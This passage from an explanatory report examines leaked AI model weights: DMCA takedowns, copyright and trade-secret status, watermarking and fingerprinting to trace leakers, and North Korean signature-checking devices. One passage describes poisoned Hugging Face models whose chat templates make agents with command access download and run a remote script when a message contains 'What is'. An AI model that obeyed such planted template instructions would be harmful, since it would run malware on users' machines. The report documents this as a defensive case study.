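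A leaked model could spread in the same way. Suppose a criminal group gets the weights of a frontier model, buys one suitable server and sells access to the model. The group never gives anyone a copy, so the leak isn't spreading if we measure spread by how many copies each holder passes on. Yet thousands of customers could be using the model without needing a drive, a GPU or any technical knowledge.

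Each customer of a hosted model can ask for something different and get it within seconds, so counting the stolen files would badly underestimate how many people could misuse the model. Offline networks have no real equivalent. A Cuban shop could show one film to a room full of people, but anyone who wanted to watch something else at home needed a copy.

The group would also control what its customers could do. It could remove the model's refusals, or keep the strongest abilities for itself and sell the rest. It would have good reason not to share the weights, because anyone who got them could become a competitor. Arresting the group and seizing its server might then end public use of the model, if nobody had kept a spare copy.

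But the group would have to let customers find it. A service on the ordinary web has an address, a hosting company and usually some way to take payments, and the developer can find these as easily as a customer can. A site that offers the weights for download is just as easy to find, and the developer can ask its host to remove them.

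## Takedowns of leaked models

Asking a website to remove a leaked file costs a developer little more than a lawyer's letter, so it is a natural first response to a leak. But removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic have each tried to withdraw material that had got out since 2023, and the results are more mixed than this limitation suggests.

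A takedown removes a file from a site or service, usually after a legal notice or under the host's own rules. If Hugging Face deletes a model's files, copies that people have already downloaded survive. If a search engine drops the page from its results, anyone with the address can still download the files. Cutting off a service that runs the model immediately stops people who never had the weights from using it there, but the operator keeps the files and may reopen with another cloud company. Few people could run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so closing one popular service could affect more people than deleting every public download.

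### From complaint to counter-notice

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code in folders called repositories, publishes its procedure in detail. It follows the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law of 1998 that shields websites from liability for what their users post, provided that they act on copyright complaints. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* notes that a single claim of infringement can carry damages of up to $150,000, so a host has good reason to comply. The steps are:

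1. The owner checks that it holds the copyright and that nothing, such as a licence or the American exception for fair use, permits the copy.
2. The owner sends a notice under penalty of perjury. GitHub checks that it is complete, publishes it without personal details and sends the user a link.
3. If the complaint covers only some of the files, the user has about one business day to change or delete them. If it covers the whole repository, GitHub disables the repository without waiting.
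4. The owner reviews any changes and can renew the complaint. GitHub treats more than two weeks of silence as a withdrawal.
5. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice.
6. GitHub restores the files after 10 to 14 days, unless the owner has gone to court by then.

GitHub checks little beyond whether a takedown notice meets the law's minimum requirements, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, and doesn't decide who is right. A developer could therefore get weights removed even if copyright doesn't protect them, as long as nobody objects. A thief probably won't object, because a counter-notice has to include the sender's name and address and accept the authority of an American court, but a hobbyist who thinks the developer has no case might.

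GitHub users can make their own copy of a repository, called a fork. GitHub normally leaves forks up unless the copyright owner's takedown notice includes them. But if there are more than 100 forks, the owner can swear that they have checked a representative number and believe that most or all of the forks infringe. GitHub may then disable the entire network of forks.

Takedown notices can easily remove too much. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that GitHub received 2,661 notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories. *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* (Van der Sar) reports that in November 2026 a single notice about four files from Wand-Enhancer, a program that unlocks paid features in a gaming app, affected more than twice as many repositories as all of the 2025 notices combined.

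### Whether anyone owns the weights

A DMCA notice requires a copyright, and it is unclear whether model weights have one. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that in the United States they probably don't. Copyright protects the work of human authors, but engineers choose only the data and the method, and the training process sets the values of the billions of parameters. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

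One objection is that compiled programs are also long strings of numbers that people can't easily read, yet courts protect them. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. That is a good answer, though a court might still decide that choosing the data and directing the training is creative enough to earn protection. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats this as an open question.

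The same paper sets out another way in which copyright might cover weights. If training compresses the data, the weights may contain a copy of it or be a new work derived from it. But this argument would be awkward for a developer because it would give the training data's authors a claim to the weights, and AI companies have been fighting such claims in court.

Copyright in the software that runs the model is more secure than copyright in the weights, but also less useful, because people can usually run the same weights with another program. By August 2026 the courts had not settled whether weights qualify for copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent and described weights as less likely to qualify than source code.

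European law offers a possible alternative, a separate right for companies that invest heavily in a database. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* argues that weights might qualify. However, Europe's top court counts money spent collecting existing material but not money spent creating new material, and training arguably creates the weights. Only people and companies based in the EU can claim this right, so it might help Mistral, the French company whose model leaked, but not an American developer.

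Trade secret law fits weights better than copyright does. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists trade secret law as the protection for weights and copyright as the protection for code. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It doesn't need a human author. The owner can sue the thief and anyone who acquires the information knowing it was stolen.

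GitHub's DMCA process accepts only copyright complaints, so a developer relying on trade secrecy has to use the host's other rules or ask a court for an order. Trade secret protection also generally ends once the information is public knowledge, so it is more useful against a single buyer with a copy on a drive than against a download that thousands of people have shared.

### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta began taking applications for LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at approved institutions could get the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the models were soon easy to get through several torrents. People downloading a torrent send pieces of the file to one another,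 so no single website has to hold it. Someone also submitted a request on Meta's GitHub page to add a torrent link there.

Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Henderson and Lemley cite one notice to GitHub dated 20 March, 17 days after the 4chan post. They say Meta eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people began contesting the notices.

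Meta's requests could remove files from particular sites, but the torrents and downloaded copies remained. Nobody knows how many people had the files by 20 March, or how many fewer would have had them if Meta had complained on the first day. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that Meta intended to keep sharing its research openly, so it may not have wanted a long dispute.

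Meta's claims did influence people who cared about its permission, but an anonymous 4chan user had no such reason to wait. Stanford researchers had trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that was better at following instructions, and they held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it.

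### WizardLM 2, 2024

Microsoft acted much faster and had fewer copies to remove, because it had published the model itself. In April 2024 its researchers released WizardLM 2 as an open-source model, then deleted it a few hours later. They had missed a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

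The deletion removed only the official copy. Microsoft declined to comment, so it isn't clear whether it asked anyone to remove the re-uploads. Such a request would have been hard to justify, since Microsoft had released the model as open source and a company can't easily claim that something it published is a trade secret.

404 Media concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. That is probably true of the files, but withdrawing the official copy may still have had an effect. Some people who would have downloaded a model from Microsoft may not have wanted one from a stranger, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

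### Claude Code, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. This software sends requests to the company's models and carries out their actions. The model weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, but the case still shows how takedowns work against a file that thousands of skilled people want.

- **31 March.** Anthropic published an update containing a debugging file of about 60 megabytes. Trend Micro, a security company, traced the mistake to a settings file that should have excluded it. The file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed it quickly, and within hours copies were all over GitHub. Anthropic told Axios that the cause was "human error, not a security breach" and that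 no sensitive customer data was exposed.
- **By 1 April.** Anthropic had withdrawn the update and complained to GitHub, which disabled more than 8,100 repositories. Developers who had never posted the leaked code found that their work was gone too. Within hours of its first request, Anthropic narrowed it to one repository and 96 forks, and the others could return.
- **2 April.** PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a response from Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, about the legitimate repositories. "This was not intentional, we’ve been working with GitHub to fix it," he wrote.

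The narrower request covered 97 repositories, about 1.2 per cent of those GitHub had disabled. Many of the rest were forks of a public Claude Code repository that Anthropic maintained. One fork belonged to a developer known as Theo, who had only edited a short set of instructions for the assistant. The leaked code was probably in the same network of forks, so a complaint about the whole network led GitHub to disable both. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeated a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 8,000 removed copies and adaptations. That figure must be far too high if it counts these forks.

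A rewritten version was also still online on 30 April. Sigrid Jin, a developer, had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language overnight, and published the result as Claw-Code. Jenkins wrote that day that its legal status was untested. She also questioned Anthropic's own copyright, because Claude Code had reportedly written about 90 per cent of its own code.

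PiunikaWeb reported that the original files were harder to find after the takedown, while the rewrites seemed to be gaining users. The number of private copies is unknown. An earlier version had leaked in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic took that code down too, but the larger leak still happened a year later.

Leaked weights would be much harder to replace in this way. An AI tool can read source code and write a program that does the same job, but imitating a model requires distilling it. So removing the original would matter more for weights, if the developer got to it in time.

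### How much time a large file buys

In all three cases, other people had complete copies before the developer could remove the files. They were small enough to download quickly, but a frontier model takes longer. The table gives the times for someone using their whole connection.

| File | Size | At 100 Mb/s | At 1,000 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code debugging file | 60 MB | 5 seconds | Half a second |
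| All four LLaMA models at 16 bits | 236 GB | 5.2 hours | 31 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.54 TB | 34 hours | 3.4 hours |

If a host deleted a model as big as K3 three hours after it was posted, hardly any home users would have finished downloading it. Someone with a 10,000 Mb/s connection in a data centre could have finished in about 20 minutes, if the host sent the files that fast. BitTorrent releases are also vulnerable early on, because if the first uploader disappears before the other users hold every piece between them, none of them can complete the file.

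A notice on the first afternoon could therefore achieve far more than Meta's did after 17 days. But the developer would have to discover the leak in time, and the host would have to act faster than GitHub's one business day. A thief can also wait until several accomplices have full copies before posting anything publicly.

### What people lose when the main page goes

A takedown can still help after the first day, because most people look for models in only a few places, such as Hugging Face. Once the model's page there is gone, newcomers have to find a torrent or a private contact, and some will give up. Each holder then passes on fewer copies on average, even if nobody who has the file deletes it.

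Users also find corrections, instructions and smaller quantised versions on the page. A fork on GitHub can sync with the original repository only until GitHub disables the original. A leaked model keeps working without any of this, so experts would lose little, but beginners might never get it running.

They would also find it harder to know what they had downloaded. With an official release, users can compare a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. If anyone has altered the file, the codes won't match. A company whose unreleased model has leaked is unlikely to publish hashes to help the people downloading it. A torrent has its own hashes, but they only show that everyone is getting the same file, which could be malicious.

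Criminals already exploit people who look for unofficial models. In November 2026, security researchers at malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. All five offered "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how the malicious repositories worked.

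Two of the models had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models doesn't read. On 26 November the uploader changed the template, a small script stored in the file to format each conversation, so that the model began every answer with a line of code. A user who pasted that line into PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, would start the hidden program, which could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. The other three models targeted AI agents with permission to run commands. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template instructed the agent to download and run a script from another website.

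The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November and were still online that day. Malspark's headline calls the people who downloaded them victims, which overstates the harm. Loading the files did nothing by itself, and copies of the first two models downloaded before 26 November lacked the line that started the program. But antivirus software had not raised an alarm.

None of these was a leaked model, and Hugging Face was hosting them, so takedowns didn't create the problem. Another case suggests that people can be fooled even when a genuine version is available. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reported that in May, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter carried password-stealing software and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. A leaked model would be an even better lure, because there would be no genuine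 page to compare it with. PiunikaWeb reported that within a day of the Claude Code leak, suspicious software packages were targeting developers who tried to build the leaked code.

The risk of malware should deter curious users more than determined ones. Malspark also published a free tool that finds malware added to a model file and rebuilds a clean file with identical weights. A takedown that drives teenagers to infected downloads is hardly a success for the developer.

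### The copies a notice cannot reach

Takedowns don't remove copies of the weights that people already have. Unless possessing the files is banned, people can keep using them and can put them back online at any time. Frequent removals may also encourage others to save copies before they need them.

A 2026 thread on a forum for owners of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI, shows some people doing this. In *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, users who feared that the government would restrict Hugging Face discussed how to store models. One copied them to portable hard drives and took the drives to a second location. Another kept two storage systems in different places. A third said people should back up the models they depended on, because Microsoft had removed some of its own. Someone had also set up a search site for torrents of AI models.

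A single thread can't show how common this is, and several participants thought the fear was silly. The models people saved were also ones that anyone could legally download. But after a leak, people who already have spare drives, a torrent site and a routine for saving new models could copy the leaked model before its developer sent a takedown notice.

Copies that people save on offline drives are as hard to find as the drives that carry media around Cuba, so a takedown notice can't be aimed at them. A model page or hosted service is more like Havana's SNET, because it has a fixed address and an operator with something to lose. Torrents fall in between. The files sit on many private computers, but anyone who shares them reveals an internet address unless they hide it.

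A takedown, like the closing of SNET, ends a shared service but leaves the files on people's computers. It can restrict easy public access and delay wide use, but it can't recover a copy from a buyer who never posted it. It also doesn't identify who leaked the files. Meta had approved LLaMA's recipients case by case, but it couldn't learn whose copy had reached 4chan by deleting a copy from GitHub.

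## Tracing a leak with watermarks and fingerprints

After a leak, a developer may want to know who leaked the file, who has had it since, and whether a particular online service is running the model. Takedowns don't reveal any of this. Watermarks and fingerprints can help, but a method that works for one of these questions often doesn't work for the others.

A watermark is a signal that someone puts into a file, a model or a model's outputs to recognise it later. A fingerprint is a trait that shows one model descends from another, and most fingerprints arise naturally from training.

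### Red Star and the chain of holders

Red Star, a North Korean operating system for ordinary desktop computers, comes closest to tracking a file from person to person. A copy leaked in December 2014, and researchers at the German security company ERNW analyzed it.

ERNW's *RedStar OS Watermarking* reported in July 2015 that the Red Star operating system had altered a Word document nobody had opened. A researcher had copied the document to a USB drive and plugged the drive into a computer running Red Star. When he checked the file again, a previously empty stretch near the beginning contained 32 bytes of apparent nonsense.

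Those bytes hold the encrypted serial number of the computer's hard disk. Grunow and Schiess (2017) showed in *Exploring North Korea's Surveillance Technology* that when a photograph passes between Red Star users, each user's computer adds its mark after the previous ones. Anyone who has the photograph and can decrypt the marks can list the computers it passed through, in order.

Comparing several copies of a file reveals more than examining one. For example, the police might seize the same film from two students and find that each copy carries the marks of a market trader's computer, then a teacher's, then the student's own. The teacher probably supplied both students, and the trader probably supplied the teacher. Grunow and Schiess point out that a government could use the marks this way to map connections between dissidents and find the people who create or import files.

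The chain can have gaps, because a DVD player or a computer with different software adds no mark. The trader's mark comes first in the example, but the trader may have got the film from someone whose computer didn't run Red Star. The police also have to work out who owns each disk. The encryption key comes with the software, so someone who extracted it could forge another person's mark if they knew the serial number of that person's disk.

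Grunow and Schiess also found that Red Star marks documents, pictures, sound and video, but not programs. They found the marks unsophisticated and easy to remove or bypass. The marks record where a file has been but don't stop anyone from copying it. Neither researcher had been to North Korea, so their work shows what the software can do, but not how often the police use it.

Ordinary computers add no such marks to model weights, so a drive with a leaked model on it carries no list of the people who have had it. But the developer can mark the file before it leaves, which may show where the chain began.

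### A different mark in each copy

A developer that supplies a model to 1,000 customers can make tiny changes to some of the weights, in a different pattern for each customer. If a copy turns up online, the developer can read the pattern and look up which customer received that copy. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) describes one such system, DeepMarks, which gives every user a code and embeds it in that user's copy before release. Distributors have done the same with films and music.

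The mark shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If hackers steal the model from a customer's server, the mark points to the customer. If they steal the developer's own master copy, there may be no mark. An employee who steals the weights is also hard to trace if hundreds of colleagues use the same copy. The developer could put a differently marked version in each data centre, but it would still need access records to find the person.

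Simple marks also fail when customers compare their copies. Say the mark is the customer's number in binary, so that customer 5 has 0101 and customer 6 has 0110. When the two compare files, they can find the last two digits, which differ, but not the first two, which are the same in both copies and look like any other weights. They can then combine the third digit from customer 6's copy with the fourth from customer 5's to produce 0111, the mark of customer 7, who wasn't involved.

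Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, treat accusing an innocent person as the most serious error, because if it happened more than extremely rarely, nobody could trust any accusation. They analyse a code that the mathematician Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, designed to resist such groups. It works like this:

1. For each position in the code, the developer picks a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
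2. Each customer gets a 1 in that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a leaked copy appears, the developer looks at the positions where it has a 1. A customer who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a customer who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)) points.
4. The developer accuses every customer whose total passes a threshold.

If p is 0.1, a matching 1 adds three points and a 0 subtracts a third of a point. An innocent customer has a one-in-ten chance of gaining three points and a nine-in-ten chance of losing a third of a point, so their score averages zero. The people who made the leaked copy average more than zero, because every 1 in it came from at least one of them. Over enough positions, at least one of them will almost certainly pass the threshold, however they mixed their copies.

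The number of positions the code needs is:

m = 100 × c² × ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

Here c is the largest group the code has to resist, ε is the acceptable chance of accusing any one innocent customer, and the brackets mean rounding up. Tardos proved that this length is enough when c is at least 7.

With 1,000 customers, a developer might want to resist groups of ten and accept a one-in-a-million chance of accusing each innocent customer. The chance of accusing anyone innocent is then at most about one in 1,000. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so:

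m = 100 × 10² × 14 = 140,000 positions

Resisting groups of 20 would take four times as many. Greater certainty requires a much smaller increase, since lowering ε to one in a billion only raises the length to 210,000.

Mathematicians later showed that much shorter codes are enough. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) cut the length by a factor of 4 to 10, which would bring the example down to between 14,000 and 35,000 positions. For very large groups, *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012) puts the constant at about 4.9 instead of 100. Little further shortening is possible, because *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) cites proofs that no code can bring the constant below 2.

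Even the original length of 140,000 marks would fit easily into a large model. According to Škorić and colleagues, a typical system can reliably read about seven marks per minute of video, so that many would need 333 hours of film. A model with a trillion parameters could hold them all by using one parameter in every seven million.

Keeping the marks intact is harder. Tardos's proof assumes that the group can't change the code where all their copies agree. That is reasonable for a film, because the group doesn't know where the marks are hidden and would spoil the picture by altering everything. But further training may shift weights throughout a model, including the marked ones, without damaging the model. The developer can make each mark sturdier by spreading it over many weights, but the code's guarantee still depends on how well the marks survive.

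Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, tested such codes in neural networks that sort inputs into categories. They could identify the leakers from the network's answers alone, even after further attacks on the marks, but they describe limitations and unsolved problems.

Film distributors can tolerate missing some leakers because people who leak films regularly will leave more evidence, but someone who leaks a frontier model may do it only once.

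### Mistral's watermarked model

There is one well-known leak of a model that carried a watermark. On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted an unfamiliar model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. On one test it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, and people began to ask who had made it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes clues that pointed to Mistral. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and "miqu" could be short for "Mistral quantised".

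Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was the company's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most tests.

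So the company soon had an explanation of who had leaked the file, but Mensch didn't say that it came from the watermark. He also didn't say whether each customer's copy had a different mark. A shared mark could have shown that the model was Mistral's, but not which customer had leaked it. Mistral might instead have found the leaker through its records or a confession.

Finding the leaker didn't undo the leak. Mensch seems to have left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and he didn't demand a takedown. The files were still there when VentureBeat published its article, and somebody had already made an unquantised version. Mistral could take this lightly because the model was an old one that, in Mensch's words, the company had "distributed quite openly". The watermark evidently hadn't deterred the employee, who may not have known about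 it.

### Recognising a model without a planted mark

If a criminal group sells access to a leaked model but never shares the files, the developer can only query the service, as any customer can. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, sort methods for identifying a model partly by whether they need its weights or only its answers.

If the developer has a copy of the leaked weights and nobody has changed them, it can compare the files. Once somebody has quantised the model or trained it further, the files no longer match, and a fingerprint becomes useful. One method, HuRef, calculates features of the weights that stay the same even if somebody rearranges them. Another compares statistics from the parts of each layer that relate tokens to one another. Liu and colleagues say such methods usually become unreliable after distillation or after merging, which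 combines the weights of several models. Other fingerprints need only the model's answers to carefully chosen prompts.

A natural fingerprint is useful because it exists even if the developer never added a mark. But every copy of the model has the same one, so it can't show whose copy leaked. A fingerprint can also point to more than one company. Mistral had built the leaked model from Meta's Llama 2, so a fingerprint test might have matched Llama 2 as well.

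### Secret prompts

*CLMTracing* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) trains each user's copy of a model to respond to a few secret nonsense prompts with a particular string of letters, such as "giwhabbfne". Each user can have a different string. To test a service, the developer sends it the prompts and checks whether it returns one of the strings. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case letters, so an unrelated model has practically no chance of producing the right one by accident.

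The training takes fewer than 100 examples and changes only a small share of the weights. Some examples teach the model not to react to other nonsense, and others help it keep its normal abilities. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three code-writing models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters.

At first, all ten secret prompts worked in every model. After further training on ordinary programming examples, between 50 and 100 per cent of them still worked, depending on the model, the examples and which weights carried the mark. Even in the worst case, the developer would have identified the copy, because one working prompt is enough.

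This method can show both that a service runs the leaked model and whose copy it is. The main doubt is whether it still works when users merge their copies, because Zhang and colleagues warn that merging may undermine the marks. They also acknowledge that nonsense prompts are less discreet than normal ones, so the operator of a service might notice the test.

### Marks in ordinary answers

Other watermarks appear in everything the model writes. A common kind uses a secret key and the preceding words to choose a "green list" of possible next tokens, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. If each list holds a quarter of all tokens, 200 tokens of text without the watermark should contain about 50 green ones, and 80 would be very unlikely by chance.

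A company that hosts its own model can add this preference in the software that picks each token. But someone running leaked weights uses their own software and can leave that step out. The developer therefore has to build the preference into the weights, and three recent designs do this.

*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called OpenMark, in which the language model is trained together with a small secret network that selects which tokens to favour based on the previous ten words. Training them together leads the network to favour tokens in a pattern that the model can easily learn. It also makes the mark less sensitive to the kind of weight change that would erase it.

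In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) added a secret pattern of small random changes to some of a model's weights. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for text in which their detector could find the pattern and penalising text of poor quality. The detector calculates how each of those weights would have to change to make a given text more likely, and scores how closely these changes match the pattern. For text written without the pattern, the score follows a bell curve that is known in advance, so the developer can choose how often the detector will raise a false alarm.

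*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) watermarks a model by changing only its last layer, which scores each possible token. The change favours tokens from one of several secret lists, chosen according to the meaning of the text so far, which helps the watermark survive paraphrasing. To test a text, the developer compares its likelihood under the marked model and under the unmarked original. The original has to stay private, so the method can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

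The table shows the percentage of marked texts each detector recognised when set to flag about 1 per cent of unmarked text. The figures in brackets are for a looser setting that flags about 5 per cent. Each text was 200 tokens long.

| Design | Before any changes | After quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMark | 92% (99%) | 77–91% (93–98%) | 43% (70%) after 300 steps, 17% (37%) after 1,500 |
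| MarkTune | 93–98% | Still detectable | Still substantial after 1,500 steps |
| OpenStamp | Almost 100% | 100% | 100% in news text, 70% in answers to instructions |

The further training was different in each case, so the last column can't be used to rank the designs. OpenMark's figures come from training on maths problems, and training on programming tasks gave similar ones. At the looser setting, the best earlier methods in the same test scored only 48 per cent after 300 steps and 23 per cent after 1,500. All these models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Kimi K3, so a frontier model might behave differently.

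OpenStamp's drop to 70 per cent matters for hosted services because chatbots mostly write answers to instructions. After Bakshi and colleagues trained the marked model on examples of instructions and answers, as many people do with published models, the mark remained perfect in news text but weakened in the kind of text a developer would get from a service.

### Why a weak signal can still identify a service

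After the marked model has had 1,500 steps of further training, OpenMark's detector at the looser setting flags 37 per cent of the model's texts and about 5 per cent of other texts. That isn't accurate enough to judge a single text. If the leaked model wrote 100 of 10,000 scam emails, the detector would flag about 37 of those 100 and about 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged emails would come from the model.

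A service is easier to judge because the developer can request any number of texts from it. Out of 100 independent texts, the developer should expect 37 flags if the service runs the marked model and five if it doesn't. If the developer counts 20 or more flags as a match, an unrelated model will match in about one in ten million tests, and the marked model will be missed in about one in 13,000.

Those odds hold only if the texts are independent. A hundred answers to the same question would share many phrases and provide much less evidence, so the developer should send 100 different prompts.

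The false-alarm rate also has to be right for the kind of text the service produces. Xue and colleagues set their threshold using human writing from the web. At the stricter setting, which should flag 1 per cent, their test flagged between 0.8 and 1.3 per cent of new human text, text from the unmarked model and text from an unrelated model. Those rates are reassuringly close to the target, but the rate could differ for other kinds of text. If the true rate for some kind of answer were 15 per cent instead of 5, an unrelated model would reach 20 flags about one time in ten.

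A careful developer would therefore send the same prompts to several unrelated models before accusing anyone. This is especially important with OpenStamp, because its scores for unmarked text vary with the text's source.

Even a correct match doesn't prove that the service has the stolen files. The service may be forwarding its customers' questions to the developer's own API, which the developer can check by searching the API logs for its test prompts. Or the service may be running a model that somebody distilled from the marked one. When Zhao and colleagues distilled a marked model into an unmarked one with the same architecture, the new model kept most of the mark's strength.

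Output watermarks can also help show whose copy leaked, if each customer's copy has its own key. Xue and colleagues marked three different models separately. Each detector flagged 91 to 92 per cent of the texts from its own model, and at most 1.3 per cent of those from the other two. Zhao and colleagues also found that text written with one key rarely set off the detector for another. With 1,000 customers, the developer would have to test the service's 100 texts against 1,000 keys. If a match required 20 flagged texts, the chance of accusing any innocent customer would still be about one in 10,000. But these studies used separate copies, so they don't show what would happen if customers pooled theirs.

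### Deterring insiders

The table shows which questions each method can answer.

| Method | Who leaked the file? | Through whose hands did it pass? | Does this service run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Star's marks | The first Red Star computer to handle it, which may not be the source | Every Red Star computer that handled it | Not applicable, since it marks only media files |
| Different marks in each customer's weights | The customer whose copy leaked | No | Usually only if the developer can get the weights |
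| Secret prompts | The customer whose copy leaked | No | Yes |
| Natural fingerprints | No | No | Sometimes, from its answers |
| Output watermarks | The customer whose copy leaked, if each has its own key | No | Yes, with enough texts |

None of these methods can trace model weights from person to person, as Red Star can with a film. If a customer's employee gives the model to a friend, who sells it to a criminal group, the mark identifies only the customer. Investigators would have to find the friend by questioning the employee.

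Tracing is most likely to deter people like that employee, who have a job to lose and live where the developer can take them to court. But the employee has to know that the copies carry marks, and believe that the marks would survive and lead back to them. If 200 colleagues have access to the same copy, the risk may seem small. A developer can increase the risk by telling customers about the marks and requiring them to record who opens the files. It can also stop supplying a customer whose copy has leaked, which protects the next model.

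A foreign intelligence service has much less to fear. It may not care whether the developer finds out, and if it stole the model from a customer, the mark will point to the customer instead. It can also keep the weights to itself and never offer a public service, which leaves the developer with nothing to test.

A developer usually gets its evidence when the files appear online or someone starts selling access. By then other people may have copies, and tracing the leak to its source doesn't remove them.

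## Controls built into machines and into models

Some controls still work after a file has been copied to an offline drive, because they are built into the machine that opens the file or into the file itself. A takedown notice can't remove that copy, and a watermark doesn't stop anyone from using it, but North Korea's tablets and phones won't open a film the government hasn't approved.

### How the Woolim tablet checks a file

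A North Korean company has sold the Woolim (also written Ullim), an Android tablet with Chinese hardware and North Korean software, since at least 2014. The researchers who had studied the Red Star operating system obtained one and described it on their blog. Insinuator's *Woolim* (2016) explains that the tablet accepts files with either of two digital signatures. NATISIGN comes from the government, and the tablet itself adds SELFSIGN to photos and documents that the user creates.

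A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The government keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign the files it approves. Every tablet holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. When someone tries to open a film:

1. The tablet calculates the film's hash, the short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It uses the public key to check whether the government signed that hash.
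3. If the government didn't, the tablet looks for a SELFSIGN signature, which contains an encrypted identity number for the device that made the file.
4. If it finds no valid signature, or the number belongs to another device, the film won't open.

Suppose a student copies a South Korean drama from a trader's drive. Red Star would add its hidden mark and play the drama, and police who later found the copy could use the mark to trace it. The Woolim won't play it. A holiday photo from a friend's Woolim won't open either, because it carries the friend's identity number. People can still copy such files between drives, but someone who has only a Woolim has no reason to want them.

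On the Woolim, apps do this check themselves, including the music player, picture gallery, text editor and app installer, according to Grunow and Schiess. An app without the check could open anything, so the tablet only installs apps on a permitted list. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (38 North, 2017) reports that the tablet restarts if someone replaces a core system file, and takes a screenshot every time the user opens an app. Users can view the screenshots but can't delete them. Asked to rate the North Korean engineers' work, Grunow said he would have done it the same way.

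Software updates brought the same check to phones between 2012 and 2014, according to Williams and Schiess's *Project Reveal*. In 38 North's *The Regime Strikes Back* (2017), people who had used phones in the country said the update effectively ended the use of phones to share South Korean dramas, pop songs and even plain-text novels. There are no counts of sharing from before and after the update, but these accounts fit what the software does.

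### What the check depends on

The signature check works only on machines that have it, so the government has to control which machines people own and what software they run. 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea’s Cellular Sector* (2026) found at least 24 domestic phone brands, all apparently selling Chinese-made handsets. Each brand installs the operating system, which includes the check, after the phones arrive in North Korea. Owners get new apps and media from hundreds of official exchange centres.

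Buying a phone through official channels also involves the police. One escapee, who reached South Korea in 2017, told Williams and Schiess that he needed stamps from the local police station and the security agency, and approval took about three months. The law now allows fines for anyone caught with a phone that lacks the state's blocking software.

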